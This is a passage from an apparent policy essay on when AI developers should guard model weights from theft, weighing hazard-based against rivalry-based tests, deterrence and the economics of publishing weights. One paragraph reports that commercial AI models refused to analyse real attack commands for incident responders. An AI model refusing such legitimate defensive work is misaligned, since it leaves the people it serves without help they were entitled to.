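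This goes further than the EU's exemption in one respect, because the other system's weights needn't be public. The competitor might sell access through its own servers and could later tighten its rules or cut off customers, while a stolen copy of OpenAI's model would still be in circulation. OpenAI would need to account for that before deciding that the overall risk was no higher.

Google DeepMind appears to take a similar view of collective action. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3 for AI Risks*, an unofficial summary, quotes the company as calling the safety and security of frontier models "a global public good" that is most effective when the whole industry adopts it.

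There is some truth in this as far as theft is concerned. Suppose two developers have equally dangerous models, and a state tries to steal both. If the chance of success is 50% at the careless developer and 40% at the careful one, the state gets at least one copy with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 70%. Cutting the careful developer's risk to 10% reduces this to 55%. If the careless developer had been at 10% from the start, the same improvement would have reduced the total from 46% to 19%. (The figures are invented, and they assume that the two thefts succeed or fail independently.)

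So a competitor's poor security reduces the value of good security, but doesn't eliminate it unless theft from the competitor is certain. A competitor's poor filters or monitoring are an even weaker excuse for poor security, because they don't make its weights easier to steal.

### A company's lead and a country's lead

Anthropic's clause about a "significant lead" resembles the advantage test, but it concerns a company's lead over its nearest competitor anywhere, not a country's lead over a rival country. A country's lead is the distance between its best developer and the rival's best. If a company is the world leader, and foreign developers count as its competitors, its lead can never be longer than its country's and is often much shorter.

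The table assumes that Anthropic has the best model in the world and that one month is not a significant lead.

| Months ahead of the next American developer | Months ahead of the best Chinese developer | Does the promise to delay apply? | What China could gain by theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | No | 7 months |
| 7 | 7 | Yes | 7 months |
| 7 | 1 | No | 1 month |

In the first row, an American competitor is close behind, so Anthropic may go ahead without a strong case that the weights are safe, even though their theft would wipe out a seven-month American lead. Anthropic designed the clause to avoid giving up its position for no benefit to safety, and its own lead is the right measure for that purpose. But the decision about how well to guard the weights against China should depend on the American lead.

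Most of the laws and frameworks therefore use the hazard test, and the comparisons they add are usually with public models or other companies. The table lists the answers to the four questions for each one.

| Text | Trigger | Main reasons | What ends or loosens protection | Against whom | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, Commitment 6 | Systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Harm to health, safety, security, rights and society | A more capable public model; publishing or deleting the weights | Non-state outsiders, insiders, others the developer expects | Hazard, with a public baseline |
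| SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Release of the weights | Anyone inside or outside the company | Hazard |
| RAISE Act | As in SB 53, after amendment | Similar to SB 53 | Similar to SB 53 | Similar to SB 53 | Hazard |
| Anthropic, weapons | CB-1 and CB-2 | Catastrophic chemical or biological attacks | No lapse for ASL-3; further steps depend partly on competitors | Small teams at CB-1, well-resourced attackers at CB-2 | Hazard |
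| Anthropic, AI research | Replacing its researchers or doubling the pace of progress | International security, "global balance of power", faster arrival of other dangers | Promise to delay ends without a "significant lead" | Teams backed by top-tier states | Both, mainly hazard |
| OpenAI | High or Critical in biology, hacking or self-improvement | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage; loss of control | A competitor's system with weaker safeguards, under conditions | "External and internal adversaries" | Hazard |
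| Google DeepMind, misuse | Critical capability levels, with earlier tracked levels | Severe harm once a thief removes the safeguards | May depend on what the industry adopts | Insiders and well-resourced non-state actors | Hazard |
| Google DeepMind, AI research | Critical abilities in machine-learning research | Spread too fast for society to manage | May depend on what the industry adopts | Unnamed, but with particularly high security | Hazard |

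## Which test is the better guide to protecting a model?

A government that worries about both danger and rivalry can use different tools for each. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out three separate aims. The first, non-proliferation, is to keep AI capable of skilled hacking or virology away from terrorists. The paper recommends guarding model weights mainly for this purpose, against terrorists and disloyal insiders rather than the most capable states. The second aim is national competitiveness. The third is to stop any state from dominating the others through superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. The paper relies on deterrence for this third aim.

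Under this strategy, a government uses the hazard test to decide which weights to guard, and accepts that China may steal some of its best models. Other writers find that risk unacceptable, or doubt that guarding weights against terrorists will work for long.

### When can a developer stop guarding a model?

Both tests are hard to apply to a new model. Uplift trials are slow, and the models in the 2025 laboratory trial with novices were out of date by the time the results appeared. Benchmarks are quicker, but once a model scores 100%, as GPT-6 Astra did on ExploitBench, the benchmark can't show how much more dangerous the next model is. The advantage test depends on a rival's best unreleased model, which outsiders can't measure.

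A developer can partly avoid these problems by making cautious assumptions. It can treat a model as dangerous until evaluations rule that out. It can also assume that stealing any model clearly better than the public ones would give a rival an advantage, until someone shows that the rival has an equally good model. Under these assumptions, a developer using either test would protect nearly every new frontier model, so measurement matters most when it wants to stop protecting one.

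The hazard test is easier to use at that point because the developer can test both its own model and the best public one. To use the advantage test, the developer would need to know what China had built in private, and an intelligence service with that information might be unwilling to share it with a company.

It is also unclear what an advantage is supposed to achieve. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that there had been very little agreement on the goal of American chip export controls. She thought this was partly because hurting China was one of the few things people in Washington agreed on, so they could support the policy without deciding how to measure its success. Guarding weights to preserve a lead has the same problem, because seven months may be plenty of time to fix software flaws but far too little to redesign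 a missile.

### A fixed line or a moving one?

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner distinguishes policies that target the frontier from those that target a fixed capability. The frontier gets more expensive to reach every year, so few developers reach it and a government can keep track of them. But a fixed capability, such as helping a novice make smallpox, can often go from needing a world-class computing cluster to running on a laptop's gaming chip in a couple of years.

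A fixed hazard threshold is easy to plan for, but it may soon cover every new model. Suppose a developer finishes a model every two months and all of them are dangerous enough to cross the threshold. After three years it has 18 models to guard. If a rival is six months behind, the developer would have to guard only the latest three under the advantage test.

A single developer can limit this burden by securely deleting old models, which also ends its duty under the EU's Code, or by keeping a few copies offline. Most of the difficulty is in guarding models that customers still use.

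The larger problem is that other developers will reach the same capability threshold. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) warns that limiting who gets a capability becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. Toner asks readers to imagine that bombs needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* also draws a comparison with nuclear non-proliferation, which took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, even though enriched uranium provided a physical bottleneck to control.

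These are good arguments against trying to permanently stop a capability from spreading, but weaker ones against guarding a particular model for a year or two, which Toner supports. She uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a frontier model first shows a dangerous capability and when that capability becomes widely available. Governments can use this time to prepare, for instance by expanding disease monitoring or helping power grid operators rework their security. She admits that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very fast.

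Guarding a model preserves this buffer, so a fixed threshold is more useful if it expires when the defences are ready. A threshold that follows a rival's progress would end protection regardless of whether hospitals have installed their patches.

### Can one test cover everything?

The hazard test misses broad power, such as faster chip design, while the advantage test misses criminals and dangers that outlast a country's lead. Supporters of the hazard test could broaden it by counting a rival's overwhelming military power as a severe harm, but they would then have to judge the balance of power, as the advantage test already requires. If supporters of the advantage test counted terrorist groups as rivals, it would give much the same results as the hazard test, because almost any dangerous model would give such a group something it lacked.

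It seems better to keep the two tests separate, as Anthropic does in its position on open-weight models. It lists two threats separately and says that chip export limits directly block the first, by stopping China from building more powerful models than the United States, but help only indirectly with the second.

Mixing the reasons also causes political trouble. Toner finds that people who publicly argue for non-proliferation often admit, when pressed, that they are at least as worried about losing control of AI, or that they want to stop China from stealing American models. They talk about stopping bioterrorists because it sounds more respectable. Their opponents then attack a permanent system of surveillance that many of these advocates never wanted.

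### What could rivals agree on?

Hendrycks and colleagues think the United States and China share an interest in keeping dangerous AI from terrorists. The Cold War provides some support for this. The Soviet Union was a founding member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group and also the main target of CoCom. It could gain from a world with fewer nuclear powers, but it had no reason to help the West hold back Soviet technology.

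For the same reason, China might agree to common rules against leaks to criminals, and its draft export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure suggests some interest in such rules. China would be very unlikely to agree to rules for preserving an American lead. The hazard test also gives Americans a reason to want Chinese developers to guard their weights well, because criminals could do as much damage with a stolen Chinese model as with an American one. Under the advantage test, good Chinese security mostly hinders American spies.

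Supporters of the advantage test can reply that it encourages cooperation among allies, and CoCom lasted 45 years. But allies need some share of the benefits. After the US licensing order of June 2026, businesses and governments in allied countries lost access to Anthropic's two best models without warning or contractual remedy, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

A US–China agreement to keep AI models from terrorists would not stop the two countries from stealing models from each other. China could comply fully and still copy an American model, as long as it guarded the copy. Such an agreement would reduce the hazard from theft without protecting the American lead.

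### Does guarding a lead slow a race?

The usual argument for guarding a lead, made by Aschenbrenner, is that it gives the leader room to slow down. Amodei told ChinaTalk it was "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* describes a scenario in which the United States gains a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing the loopholes in its chip controls and cracking down on distillation. If a spy then stole the leader's newest unreleased model, the leader would lose most of its room to slow down.

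The leader might not spend the time on safety, though, and its rival can't count on it to. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state that expected another to reach superintelligence alone would sabotage the other's project first, with cyberattacks or even missiles. They call the resulting stand-off "mutual assured AI malfunction" and want governments to make it more stable through agreed warnings and inspections.

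In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney breaks the prediction into three claims. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States got superintelligence first, a 60% chance that China would then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplied together, these come to about 25%.

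Theft matters here because it gives the weaker side an alternative to sabotage. Delaney points out that if China can keep stealing weights while American AI improves itself, the United States may never get a decisive lead, so China would have no need to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) suggest in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

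Delaney therefore advises people who prefer the stand-off not to pursue SL5, so that each country can see what the other is building and can disrupt it without missiles. But people who would rather see the United States race ahead should, in Delaney's view, harden its data centres early.

This is a serious objection to guarding a lead as tightly as possible, but it applies to only some models. Peter Wildeford and Delaney have questioned whether any country could turn a lead of months into a decisive one. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a country whose AI did all of its AI research could leap ahead. That may be right about a model that automates AI research, but nobody is likely to start a war over a model that puts its owner eight months ahead in chip design.

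Tolerating theft to keep the peace is also risky. China has fewer chips, so it might still feel threatened even if it had a copy of the same model. And a developer that leaves its weights open to Chinese spies may find it hard to keep other spies out.

### How much secrecy?

The hazard test leaves more room for openness than the advantage test, because it lets a developer publish whatever isn't dangerous. The advantage test sets no limit on secrecy, since almost any improvement might help a rival a little. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue in *Beyond the Binary* that the openness of each release should depend on a rigorous risk assessment, not on ideology or commercial pressure. They also point out that one company may freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

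A company's own interests complicate both tests. Daniel Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, notes that keeping a model private protects a developer's subscription income and keeps its customers dependent on it, whether or not anyone is safer. The developer may therefore keep more secret than would be good for society. A developer can also release too much, when it publishes a model to undercut a competitor and misuse harms other people.

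Commey mainly studies a mathematical model of whether to publish a dangerous AI model's weights. The mathematical model includes sophisticated adversaries such as state agencies, opportunists who use whatever is easy to get, and defenders. If the developer keeps its AI model private, the sophisticated adversaries and the defenders each look for a substitute. They can get one through theft, distillation or a foreign release, or build their own.

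Suppose sophisticated adversaries find a substitute at an average rate of *s* per year and defenders at a rate of *d*. The average waits are then 1/*s* and 1/*d* years. If *ρ* is the rate at which the calculation discounts the future, the adversaries' discounted time with a substitute is

*s* / (*ρ*(*s* + *ρ*))

and the formula for defenders is the same with *d* in place of *s*. With Commey's illustrative values of *s* = 0.95, *d* = 0.70 and *ρ* = 0.35, the adversaries wait about 1.05 years and have 2.09 discounted years of access, while the defenders wait 1.43 years and have 1.90. Keeping the model private therefore gives sophisticated adversaries more time with the capability than defenders whenever *s* is larger than *d*.

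This doesn't settle whether to publish. After one year of secrecy, 39% of sophisticated adversaries would still be without a substitute, compared with 50% of defenders and nearly all the opportunists. Publication would therefore add most to what opportunists can do. Commey measures social welfare by adding up the benefits of access and subtracting two costs:

- continuing harm, which depends on the gap between attackers' and defenders' abilities and on misuse by opportunists
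- a one-off loss because nobody can recall published weights.

He compares four policies. At the values above, the best policy is to give selected defenders the model 1.72 years before publishing it, which does slightly better than publishing it immediately with safeguards. The table shows how often each policy was best across 2,048 combinations of assumptions.

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it was best |
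|---|---|
| Publish immediately, with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Selected defenders first, then publish | 31.3% |
| Keep the weights private | 18.3% |
| Publish immediately, with minimal restrictions | 6.8% |

These shares are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose. Keeping the weights private was best in 7.7% of combinations with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones. Nobody has measured the main inputs, including how long a sophisticated actor needs to find an adequate substitute, which the advantage test also depends on.

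### From publication to theft

For analysing theft, the most useful feature of Commey's model is that it adds up the rates for separate routes. Suppose theft contributes 0.25 a year to the adversaries' rate of 0.95. If perfect security removes that route, the rate falls to 0.70 and the average wait rises from 1.05 years to 1.43, a gain of four and a half months. If the other routes add up to 2 a year, the same security gains only about three weeks (from 0.44 years to 0.5). Under the advantage test, weight security is therefore worth little against a state with many other ways to get an equal model.

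Security gains much more against a criminal gang, which may have no other route until somebody publishes a similar model.

Commey's case for publishing a model doesn't apply to theft, because publication gives the model to defenders as well as attackers, whereas theft gives it only to the thief. Withholding a model also deprives defenders of its use, but a developer can guard the weights and still let defenders use the model through its own servers.

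That kind of access has limits. When Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 break-in, its staff used AI to analyse more than 17,000 records of the attacker's actions. Commey reports that commercial models refused to handle the real attack commands, so the staff ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own machines. A hospital or power company might want its own copy of a stronger model for the same reason, and each extra copy would also need guarding. Commey suggests that a developer could instead set up an emergency mode for identified responders.

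The calculation above also assumes that the groups acquire substitutes independently and that a substitute is either adequate or useless. Theft could easily break the first assumption. If a state stole a model and then lost control of its copy, opportunists would get it too, and the calculation would understate the value of security against states.

### Three ways to combine the tests

A policy could protect models that meet either test, or only those that meet both. It could also use the hazard test to set a minimum level of protection and the advantage test to add to it.

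Whether to protect models that meet either test or only those that meet both depends partly on which mistakes are worse. Suppose each test correctly identifies 80% of the models that should meet it and wrongly flags 20% of those that shouldn't, with independent errors. For a model that is both dangerous and advantageous, requiring both tests leaves a 36% chance of no protection, while accepting either leaves 4%. For a model that is neither, requiring both creates a 4% chance of needless protection, while accepting either creates a 36% chance. Needless protection wastes money and slows work, but a developer can reverse it, unlike a theft.

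Suppose an American developer has two models. One, the hacking model, is old and could help criminals take over weakly defended networks. Chinese developers have privately built an equally capable one, but no public model matches it. The other, the chip model, is new, looks harmless in every test, and is eight months ahead of anything in China.

Most "either" or "both" rules would give a yes or no answer, so assume that they require SL4 for a protected model and SL2 for any other. Under the third rule, the hazard test sets a minimum of SL3 for the hacking model, because the model would help criminals but add little to what a state can already do. The advantage test can raise this minimum, because a state will try harder to steal a model that saves it more time. A saving of three to six months requires SL4, and a longer one requires SL5. Assume also that China's lag behind the chip model shrinks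 by a month each month, and that somebody publishes a model as capable as the hacking model within the year.

| Model and time | Protect if either is met | Require both | Hazard sets the minimum, advantage adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking model, today | SL4 | SL2 | SL3 |
| Hacking model, after 4 months | SL4 | SL2 | SL3 |
| Hacking model, after a year | SL2 | SL2 | SL2 |
| Chip model, today | SL4 | SL2 | SL5 |
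| Chip model, after 4 months | SL4 | SL2 | SL4 |
| Chip model, after a year | SL2 | SL2 | SL2 |

The cutoffs are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. The "either" rule spends too much on the hacking model, which needs protection only from criminals, and may spend too little on the chip model while China has most to gain from it. Requiring both tests leaves the two models at SL2 throughout, which would save money and suit people who want as little secrecy as possible. It would still protect a new model that was both dangerous and well ahead of China's, but only until China privately built an equally capable model, even if criminals had nothing like it. Under the third rule, the new model would drop from SL5 to SL3 at that point and stay there until a public model was as dangerous or defences had caught up.

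The third rule is the best because it matches the defences to the likely thief. It also divides the work sensibly. Developers can set the minimum from their own tests, and a government can decide on the addition, since it has the intelligence about rivals and is the one that wants the lead. The government might reasonably pay for the extra security too.

The rule is hardest to defend for a model that automates AI research. It would require SL5, because a rival would gain more from stealing that model than almost any other. But Hendrycks and Khoja fear that such a model could provoke an attack if rivals could neither see it nor steal it. A government that shares their fear might guard the model at SL5 and offer inspections, so that a rival could check how its owner was using it without getting a copy. No country has yet agreed to such inspections, and they might not be enough to reassure a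 rival that expected to be left far behind.
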